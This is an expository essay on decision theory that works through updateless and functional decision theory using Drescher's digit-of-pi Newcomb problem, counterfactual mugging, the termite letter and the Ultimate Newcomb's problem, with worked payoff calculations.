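Drescher doubted that an agent able to answer counterfactual questions about mathematics would still need causal graphs. Wei Dai, a programmer in the same discussion, replied that he had already built a theory along those lines. He had outlined it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent decides how to respond to a full box using the probabilities it held before it looked. This gives the answer Drescher wanted in the digit-of-pi problem without graph surgery or a special rule about observations.

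### The world as a program

Wei Dai begins with an agent that can read its own source code, S. The agent receives an input, which contains its memories and everything it currently senses, and must return an output. It compares outputs by working out what would follow if S returned each one on this input. Most directly, every program that runs S on this input would receive that output. The choice may also affect programs that don't contain S, such as one that uses different code but always returns the same answers, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs.

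He then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S. In Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, this world program runs S twice, once in the simulation and once when the agent chooses. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its world considers a list of candidates. The value of returning an output Y is

V(Y) = Σ P_Y(H) × u(H)

where H is a complete history of how all the candidate programs run, u(H) is its utility, and P_Y(H) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on the present input. The agent returns the output with the highest value. It gets the probabilities from what Wei Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He doesn't say how this would work, because handling logical uncertainty was an open problem.

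The formula does not revise probabilities based on the input. A textbook Bayesian who sees a full box discards every possibility in which the box is empty and rescales the rest. An updateless agent keeps its original probabilities and uses the input only to identify which of its responses it is choosing. It can ignore possibilities in which that response makes no difference, but it cannot ignore a possibility just because it has seen that the possibility is not actual.

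Updateless agents can still use evidence. In one of Wei Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and an agent scores points for accurately stating the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. If the first ball is red, the best response is 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would give. The updateless agent gives it because that response scores best across all the orders in which the balls could come out.

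### Running the digit-of-pi problem

In the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Wei Dai wrote Drescher's problem as a short world program. In words, it does the following:

1. Compute the ith digit of pi. Set E to true if the digit is zero.
2. Run S on the input "full box". Set D to true if S one-boxes.
3. If exactly one of D and E is true, fill the large box and run S on the input "full box". Pay $1,000,000 if S one-boxes and $1,001,000 if it two-boxes.
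4. Otherwise, leave the large box empty and run S on the input "empty box". Pay nothing if S one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes.
5. If E is true, add $1 billion.

The last step represents an agent that badly wants the digit to be zero. Wei Dai asks which policy for S gives the highest expected payout at the end of the program. As in Drescher's trials, an agent that sees an empty box should take both boxes, so the only question left is what to do on seeing a full box. Leaving out the billion for now, the expected payouts are:

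One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These figures match the averages in Drescher's many trials. The agent has a 10% chance of receiving the billion-dollar bonus under either policy, so the bonus adds $100 million to both figures. One-boxing is now worth $100,900,100 and two-boxing $100,101,000. The difference is still $799,100, and a larger bonus would not change it.

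The digit does not affect which policy is better because the agent does not condition on the million it can see. Step 1 computes the digit without running S, so the probability of a zero is 0.1 under both policies. If the agent counted only the runs with a full box, its choice would again seem to control the digit.

This also removes a weakness of Yudkowsky's repair, under which an agent that expected to two-box could conclude that it should. An updateless agent doesn't use the full box as evidence about the digit, so its expectations about its own behavior don't affect its choice. Wei Dai also applied the method to the red-or-green problem. The agent picks one color and gets shot, since even the best policy loses, but it no longer has a reason to keep switching.

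Wei Dai's solution assumes that the simulation and the agent give the same answer, and it evaluates that answer before considering what the agent sees. Timeless decision theory already had the first idea. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the second, being updateless, can matter only when an agent chooses a conditional policy, one that can assign different actions to different observations. In the original Newcomb's problem, the large box is opaque and the agent learns nothing before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference.

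### Using a clue about a hidden number

The three-valued game that a commenter raised against the proposal to work out dependence from proofs alone shows how an agent can use what it observes without controlling the fact it learns about. In this game, E is a hidden computation that returns 0, 1 or 2, and the agent chooses a number C from the same three. The predictor makes a perfect forecast, D, of the agent's choice. Before the agent chooses, a screen displays

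F = (E − D) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by three, so that −1 mod 3 is 2. The game then pays

10^((E + C) mod 3)

which is 1, 10 or 100.

If the agent may use only proofs, it can't learn anything about E from F, so all three numbers look equally good. If each value of E is equally likely, the average payout is 37.

The agent can do much better by always choosing C = (F + 1) mod 3. Since the forecast is perfect, D equals C, so E equals F + C mod 3. The exponent E + C is therefore F + 2C mod 3. Substituting F + 1 for C gives 3F + 2, which leaves a remainder of 2 whatever F is, so the payout is always 100.

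| Hidden number E | Screen shows F | Agent chooses C | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose E is 0. An agent with this policy sees 1 on the screen and chooses 2. If its policy had been to choose 1 whatever the screen showed, the screen would have shown 2 and the payout would have been 10. E would still have been 0, because the policy affects the forecast, the clue and the choice, but not the hidden number.

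An agent using timeless decision theory with its original definition of dependence makes the same choices, but for a bad reason. When the screen shows 0, it infers that E would be 0, 1 or 2 if C were 0, 1 or 2, which gives payouts of 1, 100 and 10. It chooses 1 because it thinks this choice makes E equal to 1. Yudkowsky's repair avoids this claim by holding E fixed, but the agent then finds the right answer only if it already expects to choose it. If it has no idea what it will choose, it values every option at 37.

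One reader wondered whether the game was well defined, since the forecast depends on the clue and the clue depends on the forecast. The commenter replied that whatever E is, the predictor can display some value of F that makes its forecast correct. This is true for the policy in the table but not for every policy. For example, if an agent chooses 0 when it sees 0, 2 when it sees 1, and 1 when it sees 2, its choice and the clue always add up to a multiple of three, so the predictor can display a correct clue only if E is 0. A full analysis would need a rule for such cases, but no rule that pays at most 100 could make another policy better, because the policy in the table already earns the highest possible payout every time.

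### Does the program assume the answer?

Drescher called Wei Dai's program "very elegant" and agreed with its recommendation. But he asked what justified writing S both in step 2, where the predictor simulates the agent, and in step 3, where the agent chooses. He thought anyone using timeless decision theory faces the same decision when linking two computations in a graph.

To show that the decision matters, he wrote a rival program in which step 2 runs a fixed program, S1, while steps 3 and 4 still run S. A companion program uses S2, which gives the opposite answer when simulated. An agent that imagines changing the output of S now leaves the forecast alone. In the digit-of-pi problem, without the bonus, the expected payouts become:

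| What the simulated program does | Agent one-boxes on a full box | Agent two-boxes on a full box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $900,100 | $901,000 |
| Two-boxes | $100,900 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing is better in both rows, as expected from the causal theorist's dominance argument. If S1 is the same as S, Drescher's rival program describes the same physical events as Wei Dai's. The two programs differ only in what they imply would have happened if S had returned something else. Drescher thought Wei Dai's program was right and his own was wrong, but he wanted the theory to explain why.

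He had a similar worry about which facts to treat as inputs to S and which to build into the world program. Wei Dai treats the sight of the million as an input, so the agent can consider runs in which it sees an empty box. Fixing the box as full in the world program instead would bring back the link between the choice and the digit.

Wei Dai replied that S is a constant, the code of an updateless agent, and not a variable he had chosen to use twice. A real agent would start with preferences about all possible world programs, then find out which it might be in by checking which ones run its code with its present memories and observations. In a thought experiment, we assume the predictor has already given the agent good reason to trust its description of the game.

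This is a good answer when the simulator runs an exact copy of the agent. S and S1 are then two names for the same code, which must give the same output whenever it runs on the same input. The answer is less helpful when the predictor uses different code. Wei Dai's theory covers that case too, but it relies on mathematical intuition to determine whether the two outputs would change together, which is the question Drescher wanted a theory to answer.

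Another commenter thought the world program was part of the problem's description, and that Wei Dai had only translated Drescher's English into code. The commenter argued that the problem is underspecified if two translations give different payouts for some output of S, and that a good theory should treat them alike if their payouts are always the same. Drescher replied that the physical events were fully specified, and that his alternative program gave the same payout as Wei Dai's for whatever S actually returns. The programs differ only for outputs that S doesn't return, so he thought the solution was underspecified rather than the problem.

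The commenter later suggested making S an argument of the world program, to show that the player controls S. On this reading, Drescher's rival describes a predictor that simulates someone else. The suggestion clarifies the intended problem by stipulating that the forecast changes with the choice, which a causal theorist would not accept as a neutral description of the boxes.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) found a related gap in attempts to make updateless decision theory precise. To compare policies, an agent has to suppose that its program follows a policy it does not actually follow, a logically impossible event with probability zero. The paper concluded that a satisfactory version of the theory would need a better account of which laws of logic fail in such a case and what follows from their failure.

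Drescher's objection does not bring back the original mistake about pi, because step 1 of his rival program still computes the digit without running S. The billion-dollar bonus therefore adds $100 million to every entry in the table. An agent that follows the rival program takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, not to make the digit zero. The two programs differ in whether the forecast depends on the choice.

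### Paying because a digit is even

An agent that ignores what it has seen may have to pay for benefits that it knows it will never receive. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing.

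Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. People who find this absurd may still admit that they would have signed a contract to pay if offered one before the toss.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent willing to pay in the even case. An agent that did not know the digit would give each case a probability of 50%, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin. Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could not have been odd. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that this difference matters.

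The digit-of-pi problem requires something similar. An agent that one-boxes in front of a full box knows that the digit is not zero, yet it still gives a 10% weight to the case in which the digit is zero. But this agent leaves with a million dollars, whereas the agent in Nesov's problem loses $100.

Nesov's predictor also has a harder job than Drescher's. Drescher's simulator only has to run the agent on the input "full box", which has a definite result. Nesov's predictor has to work out what the agent would do if arithmetic were different. Suppose the digit is really odd, and the agent's program computes it and pays only if the result is odd. Running the unedited program would show only that the agent pays when the digit is odd, so Nesov has the predictor edit the program, replacing the result of the test "is the digit odd?" with "false". The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent gets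 no reward.

Wei Dai asked how this would work if the predictor used the number 0 in place of a remote digit of pi, since the predictor would then have to compute what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that the edit is easier for a remote digit because everything the agent knows about it comes from one procedure, whereas facts such as whether 1 is even affect far more of the agent's reasoning. He thought the two cases differed only in degree. Wei Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a digit were different, so the result depends on how the predictor makes its edits. If the reward were high enough, an agent that knew the predictor's code would rewrite its own code to get the verdict it wanted.

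Wei Dai and Nesov suggested two ways to avoid imagining impossible arithmetic. In Dai's, an agent that calculates the digit to be odd might wonder whether the digit really is odd or whether it is the simulated agent, running on edited code. It could then act as though it did not know the digit, without believing that the digit could have been different. Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as the random event, since the predictor could have asked about many positions, and about half of them have odd digits.

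Nesov's suggestion fits Drescher's problem well, because the predictor picks i at random. An agent that cannot compute remote digits has to respond to every enormous i in the same way, and about one in ten of those positions has a zero. The payout of $900,100 can therefore be an average over different positions in pi, each with its actual digit. The agent still has to care about positions that the predictor did not pick, but it does not have to imagine that pi has different digits.

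### When the agent can compute the digit

So far the agent has been unable to compute the digit for itself. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks what should happen if it can do so later. Suppose an agent must write a successor program that will face Nesov's problem, this time with the millionth digit of pi. The agent can't compute the digit yet, but its successor will be able to. Deciding whether the successor should pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent considers odd and even equally likely, so it should accept. The successor must therefore pay even after it has calculated the digit and the result looks as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

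By this argument, an agent that doesn't want to disagree with its later self needs a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, and must keep using them even after proving some of the statements false. The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling". Like Wei Dai, one commenter doubted that the problem was well defined, because if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even.

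Another reader suggested that the predictor compare proofs. It should conclude that the agent would pay if "the digit is even" leads to "the agent pays" by a much shorter proof than to "the agent doesn't pay". Wei Dai asked why an agent should be penalized if the digit happened to have a very short proof. The reply was that perhaps a digit can serve as a coin only if it is harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If the agent could already work out the digit when it made its plans, it would have had no reason to accept the bet.

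The digit-of-pi problem gives a different result when the agent can compute the digit. Suppose it computes the digit before choosing, and the simulated agent does the same. If the digit is not zero, the agent should one-box on seeing a full box, because the predictor will then fill the box. If the digit is zero, it should two-box, because the predictor fills the box in that case only if it expects two-boxing. The agent finds the million every time, and its expected payout is

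0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,100

This is $100,000 more than an agent that can't compute the digit can expect. The agent that can compute it two-boxes when the digit is zero, but it doesn't need to think that its choice makes the digit zero, because it calculates the digit first and chooses based on the result.

Knowing the digit is useful here because it is the same in the simulation as in reality. The post *Doubts about Updatelessness* makes the general point with a counterfactual mugging based on a hidden bit. If the bit is 0, the predictor asks for $1. If it is 1, the predictor pays $2 to an agent that would have paid if it were 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. An agent that always pays gains 50 cents on average, while one that pays only when the second bit is 1 gains 62.5 cents, provided that the predictor leaves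 the second bit unchanged when it imagines the other outcome. The post concludes that an agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case before choosing a policy. In Drescher's problem, the digit stays the same but the contents of the box may not, since the simulated agent always sees a full box.

In Nesov's problem, the predictor imagines a different digit, so an agent that has calculated the real one may do worse. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why this is hard to fix. When an agent expects only new observations, it can choose a response to each one in advance, and its later selves can follow those choices without further reasoning. If the agent will also learn more mathematics, its later selves can reason in ways it can't yet follow. It can't plan a response to every theorem they might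 prove, so it has to hand control to a more capable program that it doesn't fully understand.

The agent would also need a suitable set of starting probabilities. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt, which rates a mathematical theory by how likely it is to pass a randomly chosen test of consistency. This gives inconsistent theories partial credit, but the method had problems when the predictor had to evaluate what an agent would do "if a digit of pi was different".

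*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a more developed method, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Roughly, no betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently should be able to exploit these probabilities. The paper does not offer the algorithm as a way of making decisions, and later attempts to use a variant that way ran into difficulties. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that the probabilities of a powerful version already reflect the digits of pi. A short program can generate pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. The algorithm therefore gives a high probability to the real digits continuing, and its probabilities cannot represent uncertainty about them.

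According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, this may even help the agent. If it predicts that the digit will be the one that earns a reward, it can adopt a policy of paying at almost no expected cost, because it doesn't expect the predictor to ask. If it predicts the other digit, it can refuse. But this works only if the imagined agent still knows the real digit. If the predictor tampers with the imagined agent's calculations, the result depends on which calculations it finds and changes. Two agents that behave identically in reality could then receive different rewards because one calculates pi in a more obscure way. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that such a predictor is unfair because it rewards how an agent thinks, regardless of what the agent does.

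Even if someone found suitable starting probabilities, an agent might not want to keep them forever. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski imagines a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given $10,000 each week to an agent willing to pay. An updateless agent keeps paying, because the bargain looks as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski expects readers to feel increasingly foolish about paying, especially if the predictor uses a mathematical digit instead of a coin.

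Demski also describes a starting belief that gives a 50% chance to being born in a world of lizards, who reward agents for updating on their own observations. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay in counterfactual muggings to please the lizards, even though it can see that they don't exist. Demski considers requiring agents to take account of each fact after a delay, but he does not firmly endorse this. A defender of the original theory would object that the agent's earlier self would want to prevent the change. Demski answers that an agent may have good reason to distrust its starting beliefs, and that no one has proved that updateless agents would choose to stay updateless.

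In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a post by Martín Soto, one commenter proposed a simpler compromise in which agents update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent would refuse to pay in Nesov's problem once it had worked out the digit. The commenter accepted this loss, arguing that such problems are probably rare and that an agent could sometimes commit itself in advance. Soto replied that an agent would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about anything, and might choose badly. He also doubted that there was a sharp line between calculation and observation.

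The compromise works well in the digit-of-pi problem. An agent that can't compute the digit ignores the sight of the million and one-boxes, while an agent that can compute it earns the higher average of $1,000,100. But the compromise has the same gap as Yudkowsky's boundary rule. An agent that proved that exactly one of D and E is true, without finding out which, would update on the proof because the proof is a calculation. It would again take both boxes if it wanted a zero.

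## Functional decision theory and two problems of the same form

Yudkowsky later tried a different account of dependence with his colleague Nate Soares. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes agents that ask which output of their own decision function would lead to the best outcome. A good predictor computes the same function, so its forecast varies with that output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) calls functional decision theory a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless theory.

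### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two calculators work out the same sum, both displays subjunctively depend on the function that the machines compute. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't subjunctively depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

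In the digit-of-pi problem, D runs the agent's decision function with the sight of a full box as input. The real agent runs the same function on the same input, so the forecast and the choice both depend on the function's output. Module E runs a different function, which calculates a digit of pi. An agent that sees the million learns something that connects the two results, but this doesn't change what E calculates. Under the new definition, E never depends on the choice, whereas under Yudkowsky's earlier definition it did as soon as the agent looked in the box.

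The new definition works best for exact copies. Soares and Levinstein also want the forecast made by a good but imperfect copy to vary with the agent's choice, which requires some measure of how similar two algorithms are. They acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such similarity. The lack of one matters little for E, because calculating pi is not a rough version of choosing between boxes.

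### The formula and the graph

The three theories differ in how they calculate the probability of an outcome. Let x be what the agent has observed and u(O) the utility of outcome O. Let do(...) stand for surgery, and let f(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when its input is x. Written as sums over the possible outcomes, the formulas in Yudkowsky and Soares are:

Evidential: Σ P(O | x, act = A) × u(O)

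Causal: Σ P(O | x, do(act = A)) × u(O)

Functional: Σ P(O | do(f(x) = A)) × u(O)

A functional agent, like a timeless agent, performs surgery on an output rather than on a physical act. It uses the observation x only to identify which output to vary, as Wei Dai's updateless agent does. When it sees a full box, it varies f(full box) and keeps its original probabilities.

In a graph of the digit-of-pi problem, f(full box) has an arrow to D, and D and E both have arrows to the large box. What the box holds determines whether the agent acts on f(full box) or f(empty box). Let r be the agent's probability that it would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Then the values are:

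One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × r × $1,000 = $900,000 + r × $100

Two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × r × $1,000 = $100,100 + r × $900

An agent that values a zero at V adds 0.1 × V to both lines. One-boxing is better by at least $799,100, whatever V and r are. If r is 1, these are the payouts from Wei Dai's program.

The formula's answer depends on the graph. If someone drew an arrow from f(full box) to E, because the agent can infer the digit from its choice, the formula would recommend two-boxing. The definition gives a good reason to leave that arrow out, but nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake if someone put it in. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that works out what would be true if any given logical statement were true, but they could not see how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has an accurate graph. Pearl explained how to discover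 causal graphs by observation and experiment, and they say that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

Even with the right graph, the agent can go wrong if it conditions on its observation x after the surgery. In the causal formula, the order doesn't matter, because the agent's act comes later than x and has no effect on it. In the functional graph, however, f(full box) helps determine whether the box is full, so if the agent sets this output first and then conditions on seeing the million, Drescher's original difficulty returns, even though no arrow leads to pi.

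| How the agent calculates | Chance of a zero if it one-boxes | Chance of a zero if it two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow to E, no conditioning on the full box | 10% | 10% |
| No arrow to E, conditions before surgery | Depends on what it expected to do | The same as for one-boxing |
| No arrow to E, conditions after surgery | 0% | 100% |
| Arrow from f(full box) to E | 0% | 100% |

The second row is Yudkowsky's repair of timeless decision theory, which can recommend two-boxing to an agent that already expected to two-box. To recommend one-boxing whatever the agent expected, functional decision theory has to be updateless about the contents of the box, and its formula is. (When Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the ordinary transparent boxes, they write the observation into the expression they maximize, but the figures that follow still count cases in which the box is empty.)

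But the agent doesn't have to choose a whole policy at once. It can vary its response to a full box while remaining unsure about its response to an empty one, since r made no difference to the result. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares policies, but they say the choice between versions matters only in certain problems with several agents.

### The termite letter

Soares and a colleague introduced another problem with the same logical form, "XOR blackmail", in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. It involves termites instead of arithmetic. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if she has termites or would pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule and asks for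 the $1,000. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

If the forecast is always right, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter. She loses $1,000,000 | Letter. She loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter. She loses $1,000,000 | No letter. She loses nothing |

Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The expected losses are:

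Payers: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refusers: p × $1,000,000

On average, payers lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusers, where p is the chance of termites. If p is 10%, payers lose an average of $100,900 and refusers lose $100,000. Apart from the cost, being willing to pay changes which houses get letters, but not how often they have termites.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying. Given the letter, paying means that the house is sound and the loss is $1,000, while refusing means that it has termites and the loss is $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a predictor who knows this can extract money from evidential agents by sending them carefully designed good news. The tickle defense doesn't help, because whether the letter is sent depends on how the homeowner would respond to it. Even if she knew all her desires, refusing would still be evidence of termites.

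Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing, but they disagree about what would have happened if the homeowner had paid. Suppose she refuses and finds termites. A causal theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. The supposedly infallible predictor would then have been wrong. On the functional view, if she had been going to pay, the predictor would not have sent the letter, but she would still have had termites.

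Soares and Levinstein argue that refusing dominates paying, since it saves $1,000 with or without termites. If the predictor is infallible, though, their theory implies that refusing saves $1,000 only when the house is sound. A payer with termites never gets the letter, so she loses the same $1,000,000 as a refuser. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, some payers with termites get letters and lose $1,001,000. Paying then costs $1,000 every time a letter arrives and never prevents an infestation.

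### From termites back to pi

The letter matches Drescher's problem part by part:

| Digit-of-pi problem | Termite letter |
|---|---|
| D: the agent would one-box on seeing the million | The homeowner would pay on getting the letter |
| E: the digit is zero | The house has termites |
| The large box is full | The letter arrives |
| E is worth V to the agent | E costs the homeowner $1,000,000 |

The homeowner wants E to be false, so she is like the agent that dreads seeing the green light flash. Under evidential decision theory, that agent one-boxes to get good news about the digit, and the homeowner pays to get good news about her house.

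The letter is a cleaner test because it is worth nothing in itself. In Newcomb's problem, a full box contains a million dollars, so functional and causal agents disagree about whether to leave the $1,000 behind. They have no similar disagreement about the letter, since one-boxers and two-boxers can both see that paying the predictor does nothing about termites.

Whether the house has termites is a physical fact, like the roll of a die, so a timeless agent would hold it fixed when she imagined paying, and would refuse. She would go wrong if the threat depended on a mathematical fact instead. Suppose the homeowner owes $1,000,000 if a remote digit of pi is zero, and the letter arrives if exactly one of "the digit is zero" and "she would pay" is true. Once she has the letter, she can infer that the digit isn't zero if she supposes that C returns "pay". By Yudkowsky's original definition, her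 choice controls the digit, and she should pay. Functional decision theory treats the termites and the digit alike, since neither depends on the output of her decision function.

### Paying for better news

The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". He had Newcomb's problem in mind, but Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he picked the wrong example. Functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, because of what the choice influences according to the theory, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that an agent is only after good news.

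They explain the difference by dividing the world into things the agent influences and things it does not. Let K be a possible state of the things it does not influence, and let W(K, A) be the expected value of doing A in that state:

Evidential: Σ P(K | A) × W(K, A)

Causal: Σ P(K) × W(K, A)

An evidential agent lets the probability of K depend on its act, although the act has no influence over K. Functional decision theory uses the second formula but treats the predictor's forecast as something the agent influences. Both theories include termites in K.

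The digit of pi should also be in K. Yudkowsky's original definition removed it from K once the agent had seen the full box, so a timeless agent could use a causal-type formula and still manage the news about pi. Isaacs and Levinstein say that functional decision theory doesn't manage the news the way evidential decision theory does. This is true only if the graph leaves out merely evidential connections.

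Isaacs and Levinstein think the termite letter supports Lewis's charge, but offer a stronger case called Torture. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, and in each he sees a colored light. After heads, the light is green 90% of the time, and after tails, it is red 90% of the time. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

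If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%, given the light. If he does, he may be in the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself. The only possible sequences are then red-red and green-red. In red-red, the second light adds no information, so the probability of torture stays at 90%. In green-red, the evidence from the two lights cancels out, so the probability is 50%. Since John can't tell which sequence he is in, his overall probability of torture is below 90%. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture.

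Some philosophers would object that John learns only that he sees red at least once, which would make torture equally likely whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that no two experiences are alike. The probability of torture is then about 86.7% if John pays and 90% if he does not. The kidnappers still torture half of all payers and half of all refusers, but payers see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture.

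Torture has two advantages over the letter. It needs no extraordinary predictor, because John only has to know that he behaves consistently. It also shows an evidential agent paying to tamper with its own source of information. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid before. Isaacs and Levinstein compare the tampering to paying a company that forecasts migraines to send false alarms too. Evidential decision theory wouldn't recommend buying false alarms in advance, but once a warning arrived, it would count learning that one had already bought them as good news.

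Evidential theorists often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up rich. This argument now works against them, since John's payment leaves him a dollar or two poorer and no safer. They might also require that an act still look best once the agent is sure of choosing it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly change the advice in Torture, but object that such requirements sometimes rule out every available act.

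### Two displays of 1033

Yudkowsky combined Gardner's prime-number version of Newcomb's problem with a lottery in *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). The small box holds $1,000, and the large box displays the number 1033. The agent receives $1 million if that number is prime. The predictor put a prime there if it expected one-boxing and a composite number if it expected two-boxing, and it is right 99.9% of the time. A separate lottery, which pays $2 million if the number it draws is composite, has also randomly drawn 1033.

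The agent has played thousands of times before without seeing the numbers match, so the coincidence isn't suspicious. The predictor knew the lottery number when it made its forecast and is just as accurate when the numbers match. The agent has two minutes to decide and no calculator, and a runaway trolley will hit it if it tries to factor the number.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes both because two-boxing is strong evidence that 1033 is composite:

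One-box: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

Two-box: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000

A functional decision theorist takes one box. In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021), Soares explains that the number in the box depends on the agent's choice but the lottery number does not. An agent that imagines two-boxing should therefore imagine a different number in the box and the same lottery number, 1033. The match between the two numbers is a coincidence, so the agent has no reason to preserve it in an imagined alternative. The agent also does not have to imagine 1033 changing from prime to composite.

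As in the digit-of-pi problem, the agent's observation links two otherwise separate facts. When the numbers match, either the predictor's number is prime or the lottery's number is composite, but not both. Only the first of these depends on the forecast. The match therefore corresponds to the full box, and a composite lottery number corresponds to a zero.

Soares compares the theories by supposing that the predictor makes the numbers match whenever it can. Ignoring its rare mistakes, the agents receive:

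| Agent | Lottery number is composite | Lottery number is prime | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: always two-boxes | Numbers match. $2,001,000 | Numbers differ. $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Evidential: two-boxes only on a match | Numbers match. $2,001,000 | Numbers differ. $1,000,000 | $1,500,500 |
| Functional: always one-boxes | Numbers differ. $3,000,000 | Numbers match. $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

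All three agents win the lottery equally often. When the lottery number is composite, the evidential agent finds the same composite number in the box and takes both boxes. The functional agent finds a prime in the box and collects from both the predictor and the lottery, so it ends up with $999,000 more than the evidential agent.

The table depends on how often the predictor makes the numbers match, which Yudkowsky left open. A commenter objected that if the predictor never created a match for an evidential agent, that agent would always one-box and earn as much as a functional one. Soares accepted that such extreme cases can remove the differences but denied that the missing detail affects what each theory recommends when the numbers match. He seems right, because the predictor's stated accuracy on matching numbers gives an evidential agent the probabilities it needs.

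### Controlling a conditional probability

A commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* considered a predictor that makes the numbers match in only one-tenth of the games in which it could. Suppose the lottery draws a composite number half the time. In 1,000 games, the two best strategies then give these results:

| Strategy | Lottery wins | Matching games | Lottery wins in matching games | Average payout |
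|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 500 | 50 | 0 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-box only on a match | 500 | 50 | 50 | About $1,950,000 |

An agent that two-boxes on a match raises the probability of winning the lottery, given a match, from 0% to 100%. In that sense it controls a conditional probability. But it wins the lottery 500 times in 1,000 with either strategy. Two-boxing on a match only moves the matches from games in which it loses the lottery to games in which it wins.

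The 50 wins in matching games add nothing, because the agent would have had them anyway, as with the zeros in Drescher's trials. Two-boxing in those 50 games brings in $1,000 each time but costs the agent the $1 million the predictor would have given it.

Several readers took both boxes, hoping to make 1033 composite. One called this an "absurd-sounding premise". Their choice could not change the number, which is prime. If someone takes both boxes after seeing those two displays, the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and that person gets $1,001,000 and no lottery prize.

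### Playing only when the numbers match

An agent can have a good reason to take both boxes if the game happens only when the numbers match. *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) describes such a variant. The lottery draws a number, and the predictor works out whether the agent would one-box or two-box on seeing that number in both places. The game goes ahead if the number is prime and the agent would one-box, or if it is composite and the agent would two-box. Otherwise there is no game and nobody pays anything.

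Let c be the probability that the lottery number is composite. A one-boxer plays only when the number is prime, and a two-boxer only when it is composite:

One-box: (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Two-box: c × $2,001,000

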